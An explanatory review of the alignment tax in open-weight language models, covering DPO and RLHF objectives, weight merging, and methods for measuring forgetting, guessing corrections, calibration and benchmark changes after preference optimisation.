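# Capability retention after preference optimisation and weight merging in open-weight language models

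## What are preference optimisation, weight merging and the alignment tax?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Its developers train it in stages, first on a very large body of text, then on example answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. The last stage, preference optimisation, is meant to make the model give answers people prefer. As a side effect, it can lower the model's scores in arithmetic, reading, coding or factual knowledge. Researchers call such a drop the alignment tax. Weight merging is one way to reduce it that takes little computation. In its simplest form, it means averaging each parameter's value before preference optimisation with its value afterwards.

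Outsiders can best study these topics on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Merging two models requires the parameters of both, and measuring the alignment tax requires checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after preference optimisation. A company that only sells access to its finished model usually releases neither the model's parameters nor an earlier checkpoint.

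### The order of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). For example, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, a French request for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it returned three more requests for stories (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

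Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly fixes this. Developers train the model further on prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to answer in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 such prompts; current systems often use millions of examples, some of them machine-written. But because SFT only gives the model answers to copy, it doesn't show which of two passable answers people prefer. Preference optimisation adds that information.

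These later stages take far less computing than pretraining. For OpenAI's largest model in that study, SFT used just over 0.1 per cent as much computing as pretraining, and the preference stage used less than 2 per cent as much.

Current pipelines have more steps. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more of science and reasoning text, extended to longer documents, and put through SFT, preference optimisation and finally reinforcement learning. They released a checkpoint from every stage. The order also varies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a pipeline with reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and a final stage of alignment to a written charter.

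### The objective and the DPO loss

The older route to preference optimisation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It needs a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit it to people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

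P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If both answers have the same reward, the probability is 0.5.

Next the developers train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in this form:

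maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

E is the average over training prompts and the answers the model writes to them. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y given prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers of the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the model in training puts more probability on answers that the reference model considered unlikely. β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference, so a larger β keeps the model closer to it and gives the reward less influence.

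According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model's answers among the kinds on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve some variety in them. Protecting old skills is not one of its purposes. The penalty acts on the training prompts, so if those contain no mathematics, it protects mathematical skill only indirectly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts from a known result. The model that maximises the objective above is

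π*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

In words, it is the reference model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it is hopelessly expensive. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z term cancels. That leaves a loss that anyone can compute from two models and a file of comparisons:

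L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The chosen answer is y_w (for "winning") and the rejected one is y_l. Each logarithm measures how far an answer's probability has moved from its value under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's.

β is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose, in an invented case, that training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference between the two logarithms is log 4, about 1.39. With β = 1, the expression inside the outer logarithm is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. With β = 0.1 it is only 0.53, and the loss is 0.63, barely below the 0.69 at which training began. To reach 0.8 at β = 0.1, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by four to the tenth power, about a million.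 (This is less wild than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of factors.) A low β therefore keeps pushing the model away from the reference long after a high β would have let it rest.

### One round of iterative training

In its original form DPO is an offline method. The comparisons exist before training starts, and with public datasets other models have often written the answers. For cases where the SFT model that produced the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute reference by first fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Iterative preference optimisation instead collects fresh answers from the model in training, which researchers call on-policy data. One round runs as follows:

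1. The developers draw a batch of prompts.
2. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
3. A reward model, another language model or a group of people ranks the answers.
4. The developers keep the best answer to each prompt or, for DPO, the best and the worst as a pair.
5. They train the current model on this selection, and the result starts the next round.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps only the best answer. They preferred to sample from the latest model because this needed far fewer samples than returning to the starting checkpoint each time.

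Anyone who runs DPO in rounds must also choose a reference model for the second round. If the SFT model remains the reference, the penalty still measures how far the model has moved from it in total. If the latest model replaces it, the penalty starts at zero each round, and nothing directly limits the total change across rounds.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes another procedure with a similar name, in which Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best current model, and the developers added these comparisons to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and a new assistant instead of continuing to train the previous assistant. This difference affects whether losses can accumulate, because damage to a model's parameters can carry over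 only if the next round starts from those parameters.

### What the tests measure

Nine public tests recur through this literature.

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional law and medicine | Correct option of four; guessing gives 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor with more questions that need reasoning | Correct option of up to ten |
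| GSM8K | School word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | Correct final number |
| ARC | School science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | Correct option, usually of four |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity | Correct option of four |
| HumanEval | Writing 164 short Python functions from descriptions | The code passes its tests |
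| IFEval | Obeying instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas | Share of instructions obeyed |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception | True answer, either picked from a list or written out |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry questions that resist a web search | Correct option of four |

A single average over these tests can mislead, because large gains on some tests could easily hide a loss in arithmetic. IFEval measures much the same thing that SFT and preference optimisation teach, so a well-aligned model should score higher on it. TruthfulQA scores can also rise steeply. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, OpenAI's largest model gave true and informative answers 25% of the time as a base model and 75% of the time after preference training.

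### How the term arose

In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described "a general concern" that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, and they measured the effect of a very light form of alignment. They began every task with a prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they named context distillation. Their models ranged from about 10 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, they found a small alignment tax with no clear dependence on model size. Changing that test's formatting affected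 the score much more than the prompt did.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper measured the effect of preference training itself on performance. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, fitted a reward model to ranked answers, and then trained the fine-tuned model to increase its reward, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Performance fell on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag and on translation from French. The researchers wanted to avoid this alignment tax because it gives people a reason to use the unaligned model.

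To remedy this, they mixed pretraining into the preference stage by adding a term γ · E[ log π(x) ] to the objective, where x is now a piece of ordinary pretraining text and γ sets the term's weight. The model thus kept training on next-token prediction while it learned from rewards. They called this variant PPO-ptx. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot testing).

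| Test | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, accuracy in % | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, F1 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, F1 | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English, BLEU | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

F1 and BLEU both measure the overlap between the model's words and a correct answer or translation. The remedy recovered the whole loss on HellaSwag and SQuADv2 and most of it on the other two, but a gap of more than four points remained on SQuADv2 in zero-shot testing, without worked examples. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before, and preferred the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When OpenAI raised β to a hundred times its default value on the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the reward dropped significantly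 and the reading scores still did not fully recover.

A month later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion. They answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their scores on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and both ARC sets. Small models showed "severe 'alignment taxes'", but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after alignment training on zero-shot tests and about the same on few-shot tests.

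But size alone cannot explain the difference. On HellaSwag, which both laboratories used, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model gained, while OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost until OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into its training. Anthropic had no ordinary SFT stage and did not test translation, nor SQuAD or DROP, where OpenAI's losses were largest. Bai and colleagues also point out that 52-billion-parameter models produced their comparison data, which may have suited large models better than small ones. Their multiple-choice format, which wrote out the options, also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Their results are a reason not to extrapolate from tiny models, but they do not establish a size above which the tax disappears.

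### Which checkpoint counts as "before"

Both companies compared their aligned models with a base model. Lin and colleagues compare with the SFT model instead, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the tax that way. The choice of baseline makes a large difference. In OpenAI's few-shot HellaSwag results, the PPO model scored 3.2 points below the base model but 1.8 above the SFT model, so the same training run can show a tax or a gain. The loss in translation is 13.4 BLEU against the base model and 8.5 against the SFT model. On zero-shot DROP, the PPO model scored 14.5 points below the base model, but the SFT model was already 11.7 points below it.

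Subtracting the SFT baseline's scores from the PPO model's scores gives a slightly inaccurate measure of PPO's effect, because PPO started from a different SFT model. OpenAI trained the baseline for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but trained PPO's starting model for only two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, according to the paper's appendix.

The right baseline for measuring the effect of preference optimisation is the checkpoint from which that stage started. A comparison with the base model instead measures the capability lost in all training after pretraining, so it is a mistake to attribute that entire drop to preference optimisation.

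Released models make the comparison possible, but identifying the right "before" checkpoint can take some investigation. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from seven model lineages, with a base, an SFT and an aligned version of each. In the InternLM2 lineage, the release with the plainer name had additional pretraining that the SFT model's actual parent lacked, so using it as the base would have mixed the effect of that extra text into the result. *Apertus 1.5* avoids this problem by reporting scores after every stage, with each checkpoint built on the last, so the difference between consecutive checkpoints comes from one stage alone. Its pre-DPO checkpoint has already been through reinforcement learning.

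### Merging weights

Merging also starts from a "before" and an "after". Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines it as combining trained networks directly in their parameters, without additional training data and with little or no optimisation. For an aligned model and its predecessor the simplest form is

θ_merged = (1 − λ) · θ_before + λ · θ_aligned

where θ stands for the full list of parameters and λ, the merge coefficient, is the share of the aligned model. At λ = 0 the formula returns the earlier model, at λ = 1 the aligned one. Both must have the same architecture, since the formula pairs each parameter with its counterpart.

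Suppose three invented parameters have the values 0.80, −0.30 and 1.20 before alignment and 1.00, −0.10 and 1.16 after it. With λ = 0.25 the merged values are 0.85, −0.25 and 1.19. With λ = 0.5 they are 0.90, −0.20 and 1.18. A real merge does the same for several billion parameters and needs no training, so developers can test many values of λ in an afternoon. Lin and colleagues found that this plain average gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly all the other methods they tried. Developers also use averaging before alignment. Liu and colleagues, for example, combined checkpoints trained on different mixtures of data, a practice known as model souping.

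Spherical interpolation (SLERP) merges two models along an arc between their parameter vectors instead of a straight line. If the two vectors have the same length (norm), every point on the arc keeps that length, while the midpoint of the straight line is shorter. A model and its aligned version usually differ so little that the arc and the line nearly coincide.

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it came from. In the example it is (0.20, 0.20, −0.04), and plain averaging is the same as adding λ times this vector to the earlier model's weights. One can also add the task vectors of several fine-tuned models to the model they all came from, or edit a vector before adding it.

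TIES and DARE are two such edits. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, finds whether the positive or negative changes to each parameter have the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE (drop and rescale) deletes a random share p of the entries and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected change stays the same. If DARE with p = 0.5 deleted the second entry of the example, the vector would become (0.40, 0, −0.08). Both methods were developed for merging several specialised models, whose changes can cancel one another. Merging a single aligned model with its predecessor involves only one task vector, so there are no conflicting signs to resolve and only the trimming step of TIES has any effect.

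## How is a loss of capability measured?

Most papers report the change in mean benchmark score. Researchers run the same benchmarks on the checkpoints from before and after training, average each checkpoint's scores with every benchmark weighted equally, and take the difference between the two averages.

The same fall in a mean score can come from slight declines across all abilities or a collapse in one. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 stories and then applied a variant of DPO. Over the two stages, the model's mean score on six tests fell from 0.658 to 0.587. Its HellaSwag score was unchanged, while its GSM8K score fell from 0.756 to 0.511, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the mean. The preference stage contributed only 0.008 of the 0.071 drop.

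A test score is also an average over questions, so the same problem occurs within each test. In another experiment, Yamamoto and Kawahara asked Qwen3-8B 8,819 questions about facts that change over time, such as a footballer's team in a given year. Accuracy fell from 0.901 to 0.870 during the preference stage. The model got 1,001 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 725 right that it had previously got wrong, so the result changed on nearly one question in five. Of the new wrong answers, 72% were the answer to another case in the dataset, and only 5% were the outdated fact.

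### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that gains and losses of knowledge should not cancel, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare results question by question. Suppose, in an invented case, that a model answers 1,000 four-option questions before and after training:

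| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 180 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) is the share that go from wrong to right:

F = 180 / 1,000 = 0.18

BT = 80 / 1,000 = 0.08

The difference between F and BT is the ten-point drop in accuracy. Readers cannot work out either value from a paper that publishes only the accuracies before and after. If a model got 800 of the 1,000 questions right before and 700 right after, it could have lost anywhere from 100 to 300 correct answers.

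Papers also differ in what they divide by. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the share of initially correct answers that the model loses, which here is 180 out of 800, or 22.5%. This is a more natural measure of how much of its original ability the model has lost, but it becomes unstable when the model had few correct answers to begin with. The paper sets a minimum number of initially correct answers, and one arithmetic test fell short of it.

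### Sampling error

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given a somewhat different drop. To estimate by how much, count each lost answer as −1, each gained answer as +1 and every other question as 0. The mean of these values is BT − F and the mean of their squares is F + BT, so the standard error of the change is

SE = √( ( F + BT − (F − BT)² ) / N )

In the example, the standard error of the drop is √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 7 to 13 points. A formula for two independent samples would give a standard error of 1.9 points, because it doesn't account for both checkpoints answering the same questions. If the model had lost 100 answers and gained none, the drop would be the same but its standard error would be only 0.9 points.

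On small tests, the standard error can be as large as the effect. If a model stops solving 16 of HumanEval's 164 problems and starts solving 8 others, its score falls by 4.9 percentage points with a standard error of 3.0, which is weak evidence of any loss.

The formula accounts only for the choice of questions. Scores can also change when a model is trained again with a different random seed. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained their main configuration with three seeds, and the best checkpoints scored 59.2%, 59.9% and 56.6% on 4,609 questions about the stories. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.75 points, more than twice the sampling error of a single score on that many questions.

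Models also choose their words partly at random. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some of this randomness in place, so even an unchanged model would flip on some questions in a second run. One remedy is to ask each question many times and estimate the model's probability of success. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) does this at successive checkpoints and measures how far the model has fallen below its best past score. But the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. A model with a constant 50% chance of success on a question, tested 160 times at each of ten checkpoints, will on average have a best score of about 56%, so it will seem to have forgotten something. To avoid this, the paper splits the 160 answers at random into two halves, so that the noise affecting the choice of best checkpoint does not also affect the estimate of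 the loss. This can understate real forgetting, but a clear loss that remains after the split is hard to attribute to noise.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some flips between right and wrong answers come from guessing. A model may pick the right option by luck before training and a wrong one afterwards, with no change in its knowledge. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the accuracy before and after training and the number of options, k.

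They assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess. Since guesses fail k − 1 times for each time they succeed, a model with accuracy a has a share of lucky answers equal to

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

In the example, the 200 wrong answers before training imply about 67 lucky ones, and the 300 wrong answers afterwards imply 100.

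For a loss to be due to chance, the model must guess luckily before training and answer wrongly after it. Multiplying the two shares gives

F_chance = ( (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) ) · (1 − a_after) = 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02

A chance gain requires a wrong answer before and a lucky guess after, which comes to 0.20 × 0.10, again 0.02. The chance-loss and chance-gain terms are always equal because they multiply the same two numbers. Subtracting 0.02 from each measure, and replacing any negative result with zero, gives a corrected forgetting of 0.16 and a corrected backward transfer of 0.06. The net drop is still ten points. Unless a negative result is replaced with zero, the correction changes only the estimate of how much knowledge the model lost and gained.

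The same reasoning sets a ceiling on forgetting, since a model cannot forget what it never knew:

F_max = a_before − x_before = (k · a_before − 1) / (k − 1) = 0.73

Dividing 0.16 by 0.73 suggests that the model lost about 22% of what it knew.

The ceiling is most useful when a model starts near chance. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, trained separate add-on modules for four values such as honesty and helpfulness, merged them, and then checked for an alignment tax on GSM8K and GPQA. They found no large degradation. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 25.9% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, so its ceiling was about one point. That test could not have shown a large loss of scientific knowledge, whatever the training had done. (Kim and Lee themselves say that two tests cannot establish that reasoning survived.)

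*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports this headroom for each test before training, with a confidence interval. The interval matters because the correction multiplies sampling error by k / (k − 1), where k is the number of answer options. This increases the error by a third on a four-option test and doubles it on a yes-or-no test.

### Two doubtful assumptions

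The first assumption, that a model guesses evenly among the options when it lacks the answer, often fails because the model can rule some out. If the model in the example could always discard two wrong options of the four, half its guesses would be correct, and the chance term would be 0.06 instead of 0.02. A model might also favour one option when guessing. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer* checks for this on a yes-or-no test about pictures. The share of "yes" answers stayed between 0.44 and 0.49 in every reported run, which is close enough to even.

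The second assumption is that guesses before and after training are independent. The formula requires a stronger assumption, that the model is no more likely to get a question wrong after training if it had guessed it correctly before than it is for any other question. This is implausible, because the model probably still does not know the answers it did not know before training.

The formula can give a positive forgetting score for a model that has not changed. Suppose a model reliably answers 733 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses at random on the other 267, getting 67 right. If the test is repeated with fresh guesses, about 50 of the 67 correct guesses turn wrong, and about 50 of the 200 wrong ones turn right. The formula removes only 13 flips in each direction, so the unchanged model shows a corrected forgetting of 3.7%. That is not negligible compared with the low-to-moderate forgetting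 that Harmon and colleagues report for most released models. If the model instead repeats its old guesses exactly, chance produces no flips and the formula subtracts too much.

A direct control is to test the unchanged checkpoint twice and count the flips. This requires neither assumption, but it doubles the compute needed to test that checkpoint.

### False losses and gains from the test format

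Even a perfect correction for guessing would leave differences caused by the format of the questions. Aligned models are trained on conversations in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins, while base models are trained on running text. Test questions can take either form, and a model may do badly in the one it is not used to.

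Yamamoto and Kawahara found an extreme case when they tested Gemma4-E2B-it, a small chat model from Google, on MMLU without its chat template. They compared the probabilities it assigned to each option as a plain continuation of the question. It scored 0.290, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. A second software library gave the same result, which makes a programming error unlikely. After further training on plain text about an unrelated set of facts, the model scored 0.528. The gain came from readapting the model to plain text, since the unrelated facts could hardly have taught it the answers to another quarter of MMLU. By the ceiling formula, the original model "knew" only about 5% of the test, so an item-level analysis would have been just as misleading as the average. Yamamoto and Kawahara discarded this baseline and compared only the later checkpoints.

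Free-form answers pose a different problem because a program has to find the final answer in the text. Kim and Lee tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K without worked examples and extracted its answers by pattern matching. The model scored 58.4% before their training, 75.7% after ordinary DPO and 81.0% after their own method. They attribute part of this unusually large gain to better compliance with the answer format. This fits their result for the 3B model, which scored 56.3% before training, barely below the 7B model. Such a small gap would be odd if the test measured only arithmetic. They do not say how much of the gain is real, and finding out would require a second extraction method or a person reading the answers.

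The method used to extract answers can also produce false losses. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers from models trained heavily on code and found that some put the answer inside a Python program, while others gave a number where the test required the letter of an option. They conclude that the forgetting measured in these models depends strongly on the extraction method.

Preference optimisation can itself damage the format of a model's answers. In one DPO run by Yamamoto and Kawahara at a high learning rate, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell from 95% to 64%. Counting the unreadable outputs as wrong confuses bad formatting with lack of knowledge, while dropping them may mean comparing an easy subset of answers with a harder one. Reporting the share of readable answers beside the accuracy is therefore useful.

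Worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem by showing the model what an answer should look like. Harmon and colleagues gave base models such examples solely to teach the format, while aligned models received only the instruction. This is fairer than giving a base model only an instruction, but the models being compared then differ in their prompts as well as their weights. The same two models can show a loss of capability without worked examples and no loss with them, as OpenAI's did on SQuADv2.

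### Knowledge that is gone and knowledge that is hard to elicit

Some lost answers will remain lost in every format. Even then, the model may still hold the fact and fail to produce it. Yamamoto and Kawahara write the distinction as a product:

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(elicited | stored)

Accuracy is the probability that the parameters encode a fact (storage) multiplied by the probability that the model states an encoded fact when asked (elicitation). If storage is 0.9 and elicitation is 0.8, accuracy is 0.72. A fall in accuracy to 0.63 could mean that elicitation has dropped to 0.7 or that storage has dropped to about 0.79, and the score alone does not show which. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure has the same limit, for gains as well as losses.

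Evidence for the difference has to come from changing how the model answers. After training on the synthetic text about the 265 stories, Yamamoto and Kawahara's Llama model scored 56.2% on questions about them, usually giving an option with no reasoning. After further training with their DPO variant, it recalled the story first, in about 200 words on average, and its accuracy rose to 59.2%. It reliably answered 443 questions that both the earlier checkpoint and an ordinary DPO model reliably missed, but reliably missed 303 that both of them reliably answered. The preference data contained correct answers drawn from the stories, so the model could have learned some facts at this stage. But ordinary DPO on data with the same correct answers brought no clear improvement, so better elicitation is the more likely reason for most of the gain.

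Researchers can also look for forgetting in a model's hidden representations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained on an artificial grammar, so the experimenters know every rule it has learned. They fine-tune the model on a version of the grammar that lacks some of the rules, then compare its outputs with its hidden representations. The paper distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in the representations. A test of outputs alone would count both as forgetting. This distinction is harder to draw in a full-sized model because natural language has no complete list of rules to check against.

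### Calibration

Accuracy also does not measure whether a model's confidence is justified. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can use the probability the model gives its chosen option as its confidence. For written answers, they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or sample several answers and see how many agree.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

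ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

If preference optimisation leaves the same 74 answers right but raises the confidence of every answer to 95%, accuracy stays the same but ECE rises to 0.21. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check is then considerably worse off.

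However, a low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gave every answer 74% confidence would have an ECE of zero here, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

### More uniform answers

Estimating confidence from repeated samples works only if the samples can differ. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether they still do after alignment. Liu uses "alignment tax" more narrowly than usual, to mean the damage to such confidence estimates. For each TruthfulQA question, Liu drew ten answers and grouped those with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of 200 questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B, and on 28.5% for the aligned version. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

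When all ten answers to a question agree, agreement indicates complete confidence whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot distinguish the two. Token probabilities still provided a little information. An uncertainty measure based on them ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The size of the effect varies greatly with the training recipe. In the lineage from Mistral-7B to Zephyr, the share of questions with a single group was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In the Tulu 3 lineage, built on Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.5%, although the last checkpoint had also been through reinforcement learning. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO and not to SFT, but the Zephyr figures do not fully support this. Three of the 200 questions had a single group after SFT and eight did after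 DPO, and the average number of groups fell by about as much during SFT as during DPO.

The measure is also sensitive to test settings. Most of Liu's tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the aligned Qwen model's share of questions with a single answer group from 32% to 8%. In a check with 30 questions, a compressed version of Mistral-7B-Instruct had a single group on 63% of questions at one similarity threshold and on 7% at a slightly stricter one. Liu reports 1.0% elsewhere for the same model at a looser threshold, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The difference between base and aligned Qwen is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages are not comparable across studies. Uniformity is also not always a defect, since a user would want ten identical answers if the answer is correct.

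### Predicting what people do

Some abilities have no correct answer that a benchmark can score. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models from the same developers predict human choices. They used 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model the history of a game up to a decision, recorded the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject", and correlated these with what the person had done.

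The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of nearly ten to one. Shapira and colleagues also dealt with the format problem directly. With the same plain prompt for both models, the base model still won by five to one, and with the aligned model's chat template for both, by 5.3 to one. Format may explain part of the original ratio, but most of the advantage lies in the weights. (The comparisons are not fully independent, as Qwen models supply 97 of the 235.)

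The result reverses in simpler settings. Aligned models predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the bargaining game, they predicted better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but worse from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that general forgetting would have made the aligned models' predictions worse in every setting. They propose instead that alignment moves predictions towards approved or textbook behaviour, which people follow fairly well in a single decision but abandon once they have someone to punish or reward.

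This argument rules out a uniform decline but not a narrower loss, such as a weaker ability to use the history of a long game. The aligned models fall behind just when that history begins to matter. The comparison also starts from base models, so the difference includes the effect of SFT.

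## What does one round of preference optimisation do to benchmark scores?

Most of the evidence comes from research groups testing a new preference method. They train a separate copy of the same starting model with each of several methods, usually in one pass over the same comparisons, and run every copy through the same benchmarks.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tested one round of preference optimisation with nine methods on four starting models, and later groups have reused their pipeline and released checkpoints. The two Base models are Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B after SFT on public conversations. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers of many different models. The two Instruct models are finished chat models from Mistral and Meta. Each wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picked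 the best and the worst.

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, drops DPO's reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and asks the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Of the other methods, KTO and ORPO appear again below. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. ORPO combines a preference term with the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, so the model keeps learning to imitate that answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one Base and one Instruct model.

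| Model and method | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base, before | 60.1 | 58.3 | 80.8 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| DPO | 58.5 | 61.3 | 83.6 | 53.1 | 21.8 |
| SimPO | 59.2 | 62.6 | 83.6 | 50.7 | 22.2 |
| KTO | 60.9 | 62.4 | 84.9 | 56.6 | 38.5 |
| ORPO | 63.2 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 47.9 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, before | 67.1 | 61.0 | 78.6 | 51.7 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 64.0 | 80.8 | 59.0 | 49.8 |
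| SimPO | 65.6 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 60.7 | 50.7 |
| KTO | 66.4 | 63.6 | 79.5 | 58.2 | 57.0 |
| ORPO | 66.4 | 61.0 | 79.4 | 54.4 | 64.6 |

### Knowledge and common sense

MMLU scores changed little, by between −2.7 and +3.1 points across all 36 runs (nine methods on four models), and by less than 1.5 points in either direction in every run outside the Mistral Base model. ARC and HellaSwag scores each rose in 28 of the 36 runs. Meng and colleagues hypothesise that UltraFeedback may contain prompts similar to these two tests, in which case the gains would partly reflect training on similar prompts.

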